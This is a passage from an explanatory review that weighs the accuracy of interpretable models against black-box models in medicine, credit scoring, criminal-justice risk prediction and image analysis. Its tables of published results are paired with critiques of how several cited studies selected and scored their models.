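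Recovering a rule is still a useful test because it shows which kinds of rule a method can express. Without if-then branches, Brush's AUPRC fell from 0.99 to 0.78 on the CART score and from 0.95 to 0.88 on a simplified version of the Modified Early Warning Score. But an ordinary decision tree matched Brush on CART with about half the nodes, since that score consists entirely of thresholds.

Decision trees represented arithmetic relationships poorly. When the target was mean arterial pressure, a weighted sum of two blood-pressure readings, they averaged more than 11,000 nodes and an R² of 0.81, compared with 13 nodes and an R² of 1.00 for Brush.

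Aldeia and colleagues also found that some Brush models with a high AUPRC were no better than chance at sorting patients into high and low risk. AUPRC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a model can rank them well and still have a useless cut-off. A hospital has to test the cut-off separately.

### Time until death or relapse

Doctors often need to know when an event is likely, not only whether it will happen. Data on this are incomplete, because some patients leave a study before the event occurs. The standard Cox model handles such data. It multiplies a baseline risk, which changes over time but is the same for everyone, by a factor that depends on a weighted sum of the patient's inputs. Rovito and Virgolin (2025), in *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression*, replaced the inputs in that sum with evolved expressions $f_j$:

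$$h(t,\mathbf{x}) = h_0(t)\,\exp\Bigl(\sum_j \theta_j f_j(\mathbf{x})\Bigr)$$

Here $h(t,\mathbf{x})$ is the risk at time *t* for a patient who has not yet had the event, $h_0(t)$ is the baseline risk, and the θs are fitted weights. Each expression could have at most seven nodes, and the search favoured formulas with few distinct inputs.

They tested the method on five datasets, each with 50 random splits into training and test data. The measure was the concordance index, which is roughly the share of pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the medians:

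| Dataset | Formula, 3 inputs | Largest formula | Largest Cox model | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBC2 (liver disease) | 0.758 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.784 | 0.800 |
| Support2 (seriously ill inpatients) | 0.652 | 0.649 | 0.666 | 0.652 | 0.662 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 0.736 | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Metabric (breast cancer) | 0.668 | 0.664 | 0.669 | 0.668 | 0.671 |
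| Metabric, relapse | 0.615 | 0.608 | 0.602 | 0.617 | 0.621 |

Both black-box models were significantly better than the largest formula on the liver and relapse data. Neither was significantly better on the other three datasets, and on one of these, Framingham, the formula significantly beat the forest. Rovito and Virgolin did not test a neural network.

The largest Cox models did about as well as the largest formulas, so a hospital that can collect every input gains little from using evolved formulas. The formulas did better than the Cox models when only a few inputs were allowed. With three inputs, the breast-cancer formula scored 0.668 and the Cox model 0.634. That formula also matched boosted trees that used every input, and a hospital using it would have fewer measurements to pay for.

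A formula with few inputs can still be obscure. One of the three-input formulas for seriously ill patients is

$$0.176\ln|x_1| + 0.06\ln|3.428x_{27}+2.681x_{41}| - 0.053\ln\bigl|\ln|x_{27}|+0.268\bigr| - 1.195$$

Few doctors could explain what the logarithm of a logarithm means for a patient, even though anyone with a calculator can evaluate the formula. Rovito and Virgolin acknowledge that their safeguards against numerical errors, such as the absolute values, probably make the formulas harder to interpret.

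### Large leads in small studies

Two other studies report that formulas outperformed black-box models by wide margins. Ferrari, Arina and colleagues (2024), in *Using interpretable machine learning to predict bloodstream infection and antimicrobial resistance*, relied on data that doctors have when a patient enters intensive care, two to three days before laboratory culture results are available. From more than 5,000 patients at two London hospitals, they kept the 1,142 with complete data, of whom 132 had an infection.

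A formula with three inputs predicted infection with an AUROC of 0.79. The best of ten other methods, a logistic regression with 24 inputs, reached 0.61. For infections resistant to at least one drug, the figures were 0.86 and 0.66. The formulas also led on F1, with 0.42 against 0.24 for infection, but that comparison is uneven because the evolutionary search optimised F1 directly, while many of the other models labelled almost everyone as uninfected. A lower cut-off might have improved those models' F1 considerably.

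AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so that lead needs another explanation. It may be due to chance, since the test group had only about 26 infected patients. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.90 around the formula's AUROC of 0.79. Selection may also have raised the score. Ferrari and colleagues report the formula with the highest AUROC and the one with the highest F1, and leave the choice of a model for clinical use to future work. If they picked these two by their test results, both scores are too high. The infection formula with the best F1 had an AUROC of only 0.69.

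The paper's tables also contain errors. A resistance formula with the printed sensitivity of 0.91 and specificity of 0.29 would have an accuracy of about 0.35, not the printed 0.78. The average white-cell count is 264 in infected patients and 15 in the others. A single record of about 33,000, perhaps entered in the wrong unit, would explain the higher average and its huge standard deviation. The lead may be real, but it needs to be confirmed in other patients.

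Chen, Vinsen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepPySR*, extend PySR so that the search increasingly replaces inputs with constants, which removes irrelevant inputs from the formula. Their clinical results include:

| Task | People | Measure | DeepPySR | PySR | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body fat | 252 | R² | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Heart disease | 303 | F1 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Stroke | 5,110 or 43,400 | F1 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
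| Diabetes, three classes | 253,680 | F1 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

A fifth task was to predict body mass index from early-childhood data. A random forest did better than DeepPySR at age 8, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.73, but DeepPySR did better at every later age.

These scores are probably optimistic. Chen and colleagues tried 27 search settings for each dataset and reported the best cross-validation result, without a final test on patients kept out of the selection, while the ordinary neural network had one fixed design. Choosing the best of many results inflates scores most on small datasets, which is where DeepPySR had its clearest leads, and XGBoost did best on the largest dataset.

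Even the best stroke model would be hard to use. Among 1,000 people, of whom 49 have a stroke, it would flag about 160, including 27 of the 49. Its formula is also a warning about short expressions. For anyone whose work type has a code above zero, the score is

$$\sin\Bigl(\bigl(\sin(3.14h)+\sin(3.14r)\bigr)^{0.25}+\sin\bigl(0.02a-\sin(31.44a)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where *h* is 1 for high blood pressure and 0 otherwise, *r* is a code for type of residence, and *a* is age. Everyone else scores 0. Scores round to 0 (no stroke) or 1 (stroke).

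Chen and colleagues say that the formula matches known risk factors, but its arithmetic is strange. The sine of π is 0, but the formula uses 3.14, whose sine is 0.0016. The fourth root of that number, 0.2, is the entire contribution of high blood pressure for someone with *r* = 0. If a programmer replaced 3.14 with π, high blood pressure would drop out of the prediction.

The formula also handles age badly. When *h* and *r* are both 0, a person aged exactly 60 scores about 0.2, which rounds to "no stroke", while a person aged 60 and a half scores about 0.7, which rounds to "stroke". The formula makes sense only for ages in whole years. The heart-disease formula has a similar flaw, a sine of cholesterol that switches from positive to negative between readings of 200 and 203. Cross-validation cannot detect such problems if the test patients' ages are also whole numbers, but leaving sine out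 of the allowed operators would have prevented them.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* argues more broadly that symbolic regression looks for continuous relationships, whereas clinical guidelines need discrete rules that staff can act on. It adds that symbolic regression can be unstable on noisy records with many inputs and hidden common causes. Brush addresses the first criticism with its if-then branches, but instability remains a plausible problem for studies with a few hundred patients.

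### Testing beyond the original hospital

In *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, Mansmann and Ön (2025) distinguish internal validation, which uses patients from the population that supplied the training data, from external validation, which uses patients from another place or time. None of the five studies of evolved formulas described here reports an external validation in another health system. La Cava and colleagues' test on held-out practices comes closest. None of the five reports prospective use, in which staff apply the formula to new patients as they arrive, or routine clinical use.

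La Cava and colleagues say that their formulas need refinement and validation before clinical use, and Ferrari and colleagues also call for external validation. The seizure score at the University of Texas Medical Branch shows that a short formula can be used in practice, but that score did not come from an evolutionary search.

Black-box models often lack the same external validation. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a systematic review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies had validated their models externally. Where researchers directly compared internal and external results, AUROC was often 0.05 to 0.1 lower on outside patients.

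That loss is at least as large as the AUROC gaps between FEAT and the black boxes, which were 0.03 for resistant high blood pressure and 0.05 for the intensive-care diagnoses. If formulas lose less accuracy than black boxes when they move to a new hospital, the gap could therefore shrink or reverse. For low potassium, FEAT matched the forest in the main test and outperformed it in the held-out practices. One result from a single health system is too little to rely on, so a hospital choosing between the two should test both on its own patients.

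## Accuracy in credit scoring and criminal justice

In consumer credit, the model already in use is usually readable. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), logistic regression had become the industry default by the 1990s, and nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending. Lenders usually present it as a scorecard, which assigns points to ranges of income, debt and other variables. An evolved formula therefore has to compete with the scorecard as well as with black-box models.

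### Evolved formulas on loan data

*Building credit scoring models using genetic programming* (2005), which predates XGBoost, reported that genetic programming gave better results than neural networks, decision trees and logistic regression on two numerical examples. *Evolving Transparent Credit Risk Models* (Sotiropoulos, Koronakos and Solanakis, 2024) found evolved formulas about as accurate as several older methods, including support vector machines, single regression trees and a multilayer perceptron. That comparison doesn't show how the formulas would perform against boosted trees.

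Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression*, used a method similar to FEAT, with ten evolved features in each model. Over 30 runs, its test AUROC averaged 0.942 on the Australian Credit dataset and 0.787 on German Credit. Both datasets are small and have long been in use, and the team did not run boosted trees or a neural network on them. The method also does not produce a single readable formula, because it steadies its predictions by averaging the probabilities from 100 models, which together may contain 1,000 evolved features.

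*Stacking-based heterogeneous genetic programming for interpretable credit risk evaluation* compares an evolved formula with strong competitors. On millions of credit records, the formula had a higher AUROC than XGBoost, LightGBM and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. But the formula's inputs are the predictions of other classifiers. A loan officer can see how the formula combines them, but also has to understand those classifiers before explaining a refusal.

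No published test appears to compare one short evolved formula with tuned boosted trees on loan data and report both AUROC and model size. The case for evolved formulas in lending therefore relies mostly on results from other fields and on similar models.

### Formulas with a fixed form

The closest relative is ECSEL, which Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) presented in *ECSEL*. It limits each formula to a sum of at most three terms, each a product of inputs raised to fitted powers, and finds the powers by gradient descent instead of evolution. These are its test accuracies on three datasets from lending and criminal justice:

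| Dataset | Records | ECSEL formula | XGBoost | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default | 30,000 | 81.7% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Loan default | 395,492 | 99.2% | 99.5% | – | 96.2% |
| Rearrest | 3,518 | 68.5% | 68.2% | 67.8% | 67.9% |

Accuracy overstates how well the models predict default on the card data. Since 78% of the customers did not default, a model that always predicts repayment would be 78% accurate. The formula caught only 34% of the defaulters, and XGBoost and the neural network caught about 35%. All the figures come from a single train-test split, and the benchmark reports no AUROC.

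The loan figures are suspiciously high. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), by the same team, used a version of this dataset with 42 inputs, including the total repaid so far, the size of the last payment and the interest received. A lender learns these only after paying out the loan, so a model that uses them can be used to flag existing loans that are going wrong, but not to decide who gets a loan.

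The second study is a better test of how far a formula can shrink. Its initial formula was a single product of all 42 inputs, with an AUPRC of 0.886. Cutting the formula to seven inputs reduced its size from 169 to 29, not counting the logistic function, and lowered the AUPRC to 0.885. The team then turned the formula into a scorecard by splitting each input at its median and giving whole-number points to the riskier half. The scorecard's AUPRC was 0.33, compared with 0.10 for guessing.

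Scorecards don't have to lose this much accuracy. The team split inputs at the median to isolate the effect of discarding exact values, and did not look for good cut-offs. A lender would normally use several ranges per input and choose them from the data.

### The FICO challenge

FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, ran a public competition for explainable models in 2018. It released about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 inputs from credit records. Entrants had to predict whether a customer would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and about half of the customers did. FICO named winners from IBM, Duke University and New York University. It scored the winning entry partly on how useful its explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction.

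The Duke entry, which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, groups related inputs into ten small risk scores and adds these up with weights. Each input contributes points according to its range. These are average AUROCs from tenfold cross-validation:

| Model | Original inputs | Inputs cut into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Duke additive model | – | 0.806 |
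| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Best neural network | 0.764 | 0.800 |

With the inputs cut into ranges, the four models differ by much less than the typical variation between folds (about 0.025). Preparing the inputs raised logistic regression's score by 0.030, far more than switching to any other model did afterwards. On the same data, *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) found that complex models only slightly outperformed a baseline scorecard, and that a logistic regression with smooth curves did best.

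*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) similarly reports that 10-input readable models, including an explainable boosting machine, performed comparably to XGBoost on data from Lending Club, a US online lender. XGBoost helped choose the 10 inputs, so the approach still relied partly on a black box.

The gap is larger on other credit data. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers in which ensembles, models that combine many others, consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUROC. *Enabling Machine Learning Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2021) found that advanced tree-based models performed best on a large dataset from the credit bureau to which all Polish banks report. FICO's *Combining Machine Learning with Credit Risk Scorecards* describes a project in which the company used an ensemble of trees and found that its scorecard was losing a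 significant amount of predictive power. FICO sells tools for closing that gap, but it also sells scorecards, so it had little reason to invent the problem.

None of the readable models in these comparisons came from an evolutionary search. The comparisons show that a readable credit model can sometimes be as accurate as a black box, but they don't show that genetic programming will find such a model.

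### What a small gap costs a lender

There also appears to be no published study of the financial cost of the accuracy gap between a formula and a black box, but a rough estimate is possible with a few assumptions.

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a loan, 10% of them would default, and the lender approves the 80% with the lowest predicted risk. Suppose also that the scores of repayers and defaulters follow bell curves of equal width, with the defaulters' curve *d* standard deviations higher. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*, then

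$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad 0.9\,\Phi(t) + 0.1\,\Phi(t-d) = 0.8$$

The first equation gives *d* for a given AUROC, and the second gives the cut-off *t* at which the lender approves 80% of applicants. The number of approved defaulters is then 10,000 × Φ(*t* − *d*):

| AUROC | Defaults among 80,000 loans | Extra defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4,251 | – |
| 0.79 | 4,417 | 166 |
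| 0.77 | 4,738 | 487 |
| 0.75 | 5,046 | 795 |

Approving people at random would produce 8,000 defaults, so even the weakest of these models prevents many. If each default costs the lender $5,000, a gap of 0.01 costs about $830,000, or $10 per loan, and a gap of 0.03 costs $2.4 million, or $30 per loan. The lender also loses some interest, because each extra defaulter takes the place of someone who would have repaid.

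A large bank would notice either amount, but would have to weigh it against the cost of checking and defending a black box, which may be small per loan when spread over millions of loans. The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the curves. AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, so two models with the same AUROC can produce different numbers of defaults at the cut-off the lender uses. A lender with past loan records should count the defaults directly.

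### Short rules against COMPAS

Researchers have extensively tested how well readable models predict rearrest, largely because ProPublica published records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their COMPAS scores. There appears to be no comparable test of evolved formulas, so the evidence comes from rule lists, point scores, additive models and the fixed-form ECSEL formula.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) introduced CORELS, an algorithm that builds lists of if-then rules. It minimises the error rate plus a fixed charge for each rule, and discards whole families of lists once it can prove that they contain nothing better. This lets CORELS certify that its answer is the best one available from the conditions it was given. On the Broward data it found this list:

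- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
- Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

CORELS was 66.5% accurate and COMPAS 66.0%. A judge can apply the CORELS rules in seconds, whereas COMPAS needs far more information. The newer ECSEL result on ProPublica's data is similar. ECSEL's lead over XGBoost in the earlier table is two people out of the 704 in the test set, so the two methods are effectively tied.

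A yes-or-no rule is less useful to a court than a level of risk. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, built scores that give probabilities, using 1,954 defendants in Broward County and 250,778 in Kentucky. They predicted six types of reoffending over six months and two years. For any new charge within two years in Broward, RiskSLIM, the algorithm behind the seizure score, gave one point for each of these:

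- The defendant is 31 or younger.
- The defendant has at least four earlier misdemeanour charges.
- The defendant had a charge in the last three years.

The predicted risks for scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 points are 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The Kentucky version uses only the number of prior arrests, adding a point at two, three and five arrests.

Wang and colleagues conclude that readable models can match black boxes. For the two-year predictions, the best readable model and the best competitor differed in AUROC by 0.003 to 0.017 in Broward and by 0.007 to 0.009 in Kentucky. But the readable models that came closest were mostly explainable boosting machines and additive models rather than three-row scores. The additive model for general reoffending in Kentucky has 28 steps over 14 inputs. In Kentucky, the three-row scores did worse than the other readable models, and on general reoffending over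 two years they did slightly worse than the Public Safety Assessment, a published point score that several states use.

The best readable models also beat COMPAS in Broward County. COMPAS was at a disadvantage because the new models had been trained on local defendants, and COMPAS's developers seem to have designed it for people on parole.

### Moving a score to another region

Courts often adopt a score developed elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested how well models transfer between Kentucky and Broward by training them in one region and applying them in the other, using only the inputs that both datasets contain. For general reoffending over two years, the AUROC of the black-box and linear models fell by 0.035 to 0.060 when they moved from Kentucky to Broward. From Broward to Kentucky, it fell by 0.051 to 0.086 for those models and by 0.046 to 0.120 for the readable models.

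Readability therefore did not prevent the loss of accuracy here, whereas the short formula in La Cava's blood-pressure study performed well in unfamiliar practices. One reason is that the probability of reoffending peaks between 18 and 29 in Broward, but in the early to mid-thirties in Kentucky. The two datasets also define reoffending differently, which may explain part of the loss. Kentucky's counts a new charge only if it led to a conviction, while Broward's counts any new charge.

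Moving a score to a new place reduced accuracy by at least twice the largest two-year gap between readable models and their competitors. A court would gain more from refitting a score on local defendants than from switching to a black box. A borrowed score can also give the wrong level of risk even if it ranks people well. About 46% of the Broward group had a new charge within two years, but only 20% of the Kentucky group had a new conviction, so a score fitted in Broward would greatly overstate the risk in Kentucky.

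### Why the gap differs between courts and lenders

One of the proofs behind CORELS helps to explain why nobody predicts rearrest well. If two defendants have identical inputs but different outcomes, any model that gives one answer per set of inputs must be wrong about one of them. Group the *N* defendants by their inputs, and let $a_u$ be the number in group *u* who are rearrested and $b_u$ the number who are not. Then

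$$\text{error rate} \ge \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \min(a_u, b_u)$$

If 40 of 100 defendants with the same age and record are rearrested, no model that uses only age and record can be more than 60% accurate for that group. "Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data" proves this bound for rule lists, but the reasoning applies equally to neural networks. Rearrest also depends on later events and on where the police patrol, which the court's data do not contain.

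The available inputs also overlap heavily. Most of the 40 columns in the Kentucky data count various types of prior charges, so a few columns carry most of the information. XGBoost did best on all twelve Kentucky problems, but even with about 250,000 records, its lead over the best readable model never exceeded 0.015.

Bank transactions give a lender information that income and debt figures leave out. For example, two applicants may have the same income and debt, but one runs out of money a week before every payday. This extra information lowers the minimum possible error, and a flexible model can search thousands of such patterns and their combinations. A formula can use the same information only if someone first turns the payment history into suitable columns, or if the search can build them itself. The accuracy gap between formulas and flexible models is therefore likely to be wider on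 transaction data than on the 23 summary columns of the FICO data.

Direct evidence on formulas is scarce. Lumadjeng and colleagues tested ECSEL on fraud detection in PaySim, a simulated log of 6.3 million mobile payments. Their formula reached an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.78 for an earlier symbolic regression system. The comparison includes no black-box model, and the simulator follows rules that its programmers wrote, which may be easier for a formula to recover than the habits of real borrowers.

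## Images, text and raw signals

Every column in a table of patients or borrowers holds something a person chose to record, such as heart rate or income. A computer receives an x-ray as a grid of brightness values, without columns like these, and formulas work much less well on that grid than on a table.

### Why formulas struggle with pixels

A heart rate of 130 is informative on its own, but the brightness of the pixel in row 200 and column 310 of a knee image is not, because that pixel shows a different part of the knee if the patient moves by a centimetre. The information lies in patterns of neighbouring pixels, wherever in the image they occur. The 5,000th reading in a heart recording may fall on a beat or between two beats. Single words mean more than single pixels, but their meaning still depends on context. One patient in the Chinese health-service data wrote that their knee was painful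 on the stairs but didn't hurt when they walked. A rule that looks for "hurt" and "walk" would wrongly conclude that walking was painful.

Neural networks learn useful patterns from data. A convolutional network, the classic type for images, applies the same small grids of weights at every position in the picture. Its early layers typically respond to edges and spots, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. A symbolic regression system that starts from single pixels would have to build all of this from basic operations such as addition and multiplication.

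The number of candidate formulas shows how hopeless that is. It was already large for the seizure data, and with the same four operators and one constant it is far larger for an image:

| Inputs | Formulas of size 7 | Formulas of size 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 39 (the seizure data) | 819 million | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 262,144 (an image of 512 × 512 pixels) | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁵⁰ |

A computer that tested a million formulas per second would need about 48 billion years to test every image formula with seven symbols, and none of those formulas could use more than four pixels. Genetic programming doesn't try every formula, but it needs partial successes to improve on, and a formula with four pixels is rarely even partly right. A formula that used every pixel once would have 524,287 symbols, and reading it at one symbol per second without stopping would take six days.

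### Evolving a sequence of image filters

Evolved programs can process images if their steps operate on whole images. *Evolutionary design of explainable algorithms for biomedical image segmentation* (Cortacero, McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) describes Kartezio, a system that evolves such programs for segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to a cell or a tumour. Kartezio has a library of 42 standard functions, such as blurring, edge detection and adding two images.

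Kartezio uses Cartesian genetic programming, which stores a program as a list of whole numbers. Each group of numbers defines one step's function, the earlier images it works on, and its settings. Kartezio makes five mutated copies of the current program, compares their results with outlines drawn by an expert, keeps the best program, and repeats this 20,000 times. Steps that don't contribute to the output are left out of the finished program. The user fixes some steps in advance, such as a final one that separates touching cells.

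With three colour channels as input, there are at most about 400 billion ways to choose and connect four such functions, not counting their settings or the choice of outputs. Kartezio allows up to 30 steps, so it searches a much larger space, but that space doesn't grow with the number of pixels.

One evolved program outlines tumours in stained tissue from melanoma patients. It works like this:

1. Subtract the hue channel from the saturation channel, which removes immune cells and other cells around the tumour.
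2. Blur the result.
3. Apply an edge filter to find the tumour's border.
4. Pick out small objects that are darker than their surroundings.
5. Separately, make a rough map of the relevant area from the image's brightness.
6. Take the lower of the two results at each pixel, which removes everything outside the rough map.
7. Fill the holes.
8. Smooth the edges.

A pathologist can look at the image after each step of the program and see where an outline went wrong. The 100 programs, one from each run, were scored on 12 test images by how much their outlines overlapped with the expert's (the shared area divided by the area that either covers). They averaged 0.85, and this program scored highest, at 0.89. Averaging the outputs of all 100 programs gave 0.90, but a reviewer would then have to read 100 programs.

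Cortacero and colleagues measured accuracy on separate cells with AP50. This metric counts a predicted cell as correct if its overlap with a real one is at least 50%, then divides the number of correct cells by the total of correct, spurious and missed ones. On 11 test images of neurons, Kartezio scored 0.89 and Cellpose, a neural network built for cell images, scored 0.91. Kartezio's score is somewhat optimistic because it is the best test result from many runs. Two other networks were trained on 89 images. One did no better than Kartezio's average with 6 training images, and the other did no better than Kartezio's average with 3.

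Kartezio also beat a general-purpose version of Cellpose on the nuclei of melanoma cells, where Cellpose had an AP50 of 0.605. That comparison favours Kartezio because, unlike Cellpose, it had trained on 12 images from the same group of patients. The evolved program shown for this task has only four functions before the fixed final step and processes an image in a hundredth of a second on a laptop.

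These tasks suit evolved filters unusually well. The laboratory has already stained the target cells, so colour and brightness largely distinguish them. Image analysts have spent decades designing filters for such problems, and one image may contain dozens of cells, so a few images provide many examples. Results were worse on a harder task, finding killer T cells attached to their targets. The average AP50 for separating the cells was 0.67, and the complete procedure, which also used conventional machine learning, correctly judged 75.4% of 52 contacts. Cortacero and colleagues warn that some evolved programs will be harder to understand than the ones they show, especially those with many steps.

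Neural networks have improved since that comparison. Archit and Pape (2026), in *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation*, tested current ones on 36 microscopy datasets, and observe that virtually all methods now in use for separating cells rely on deep learning. Their score averages the same ratio over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, so it is stricter than AP50:

| Network | Cellpose's test images | Melanoma nuclei (PUMA dataset) |
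|---|---|---|
| Cellpose 3 | 0.431 | 0.101 |
| Cellpose-SAM | 0.566 | 0.501 |
| PathoSAM, with improved prompting | – | 0.712 |

Cellpose-SAM and PathoSAM build on a large pretrained image model. PathoSAM's AP50 on the melanoma nuclei must be at least 0.712, because AP50 uses the loosest threshold, which always gives the highest score. That is well above the 0.605 that Kartezio was compared against, although the images are different. Nobody appears to have tested Kartezio against these newer networks on the same images.

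The newer networks have also weakened Kartezio's main practical advantage, since a laboratory with only 12 labelled images can now start from a network already trained on millions of cells. But pretrained networks are not reliable on every dataset. Cellpose-SAM's scores in Archit and Pape's test ranged from 0.155 to 0.898, so a small evolved program may still be worth trying where the network does badly.

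### Evolving rules for text and movement

The evolved rules that sort patients' questions by topic missed far more questions than a neural network did. Liu and colleagues found that more data helped only a little:

| Records | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Training on ten times as many records raised the rules' recall by only 7 percentage points. The convolutional network reached 0.82 with a quarter of the largest dataset, so the rules probably miss cases because their language is too limited, not because they had too few examples.

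The rules' performance on individual topics often differed widely from the average. For questions about preparing for pregnancy, they had a precision of 96% and a recall of 91%, compared with 85% and 43% for abnormal vaginal bleeding. Liu and colleagues explain that the first topic has a compact vocabulary around mothers and babies, whereas questions on the second may mention sex, menstruation or hormone disorders. Word rules therefore suit topics that people describe in a few predictable terms, and a clinic could leave the others to staff or a neural network. No one appears to have tested such rules against a current language model on the same questions, but language models handle paraphrases well, which the rules fail to do.

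Formulas can also work on short stretches of a raw signal. *A New Evolutionary Algorithm-Based Home Monitoring Device for Parkinson's Dyskinesia* applies Cartesian genetic programming to data from movement sensors. The method cuts the recording into windows and evolves an expression that estimates the severity of the patient's involuntary movements from the acceleration readings in a window. The task is suitable because the movements show up directly in the acceleration, and a window contains far fewer readings than the whole recording. On the longer and more varied intensive-care records, the LSTM did better than FEAT's formulas.

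### A network for the concepts, a formula for the decision

Instead of replacing the whole network, developers can replace only its last part. A concept bottleneck model uses a network to turn the raw data into scores for named concepts, then makes its decision from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis in knee x-rays:

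1. Radiologists label 36,369 x-rays with an overall grade and ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint.
2. The developers take an ordinary image network and resize one of its layers to ten outputs, one per concept.
3. They train these outputs to match the radiologists' concept labels.
4. A second model learns to predict the grade from the ten scores.
5. When the model is in use, a radiologist who disagrees with a score can change it, and the second model recalculates the grade.

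In the knee model, the second model was itself a small neural network, but it had only ten inputs, so a formula, a points score or a short program could replace it.

Developers can train the two parts separately, or one after the other, so that the second part learns from the first one's imperfect scores. They can also train both together by minimising

$$L_Y + \lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}$$

where $L_Y$ is the error in the final prediction, $L_{C_j}$ is the error in concept *j*, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. Koh and colleagues also tried all three approaches on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour:

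| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| One part after the other | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Both parts together | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee images, but it reduced accuracy on the bird images by a few percentage points. This makes sense because radiologists use these same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the knee list leaves out little that matters, while the bird list is less complete.

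Newer results suggest that the true loss of accuracy on the birds is much larger. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of classifier directly on the concepts that people had marked in each photograph. The best identified only 37.5% of the birds correctly, although common concept models exceed 70%. The human labels are noisy because only one online worker marked each photograph, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling. But when the team restricted a network to small patches of the image, to stop it from judging a beak by the rest of the bird, the accuracy that a separate classifier could get from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%.

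### When a score contains more than its name

Much of the bird models' accuracy therefore seems to come from information that the names of the concepts don't reveal. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a clinic refers every patient whose x-ray shows a bone spur or a narrowed joint, and the network gives these scores for bone spurs:

| Spur | Narrowed joint | Correct decision | Spur score |
|---|---|---|---|
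| No | No | Don't refer | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Refer | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Refer | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Refer | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the spur score is right every time. But a score of 0.4 has come to mean "no spur, but refer", and the second model can get every decision right by referring anyone who scores above 0.25. If a radiologist sees that there is no spur and correctly changes 0.4 to 0, the second model wrongly cancels the referral of a patient with a narrowed joint.

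Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this kind of leakage by

$$\text{CTL} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c;y)-I(c;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the decision *y*, and *I* is how much of that uncertainty disappears when one knows the score $\hat c$ or the true concept *c*. If spurs and narrowing each occur in half of the patients, independently, knowing whether there is a spur removes 38% of the uncertainty about the referral. The leaky score removes all of it, so its CTL is 0.62. A companion measure captures how much the scores reveal about each other.

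Ordinary accuracy tests can miss leakage. On a small artificial dataset, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that were both about 99% accurate on the concepts and on the final task. When they replaced the models' concept scores with the true concepts, one model did as well as a final step trained on true concepts, while the other fell 30 percentage points short.

They also describe how leakage could arise in cancer care. A model recommends treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of those concepts. In training, the network may learn to encode any clues about spread in the score for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommended treatment changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

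Rounding every score to yes or no and training the two parts separately prevents the trick in the referral example. Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage in such models. Training both parts together with a small λ made leakage worse. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model, the most accurate of their three, used a λ of only 0.01 for each concept.

Rounding is not enough if the labels are poor. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with what people marked in the individual photographs only 82% of the time. A model that labelled only what each photograph shows would therefore score about 82%, yet Koh and colleagues reported about 97%. To score that high, a network has to recognise the species and fill in its usual attributes, including ones the photograph doesn't show. Even yes-or-no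 answers can then encode the species, since eight of them can distinguish 256 species.

In the patch experiment, the models also often used the bird's head to predict what its body, wings and tail looked like, even though each concept score came from a small part of the image. Covering the relevant body part hardly changed the scores in a concept embedding model, a popular variant that passes a long list of numbers per concept to the final step.

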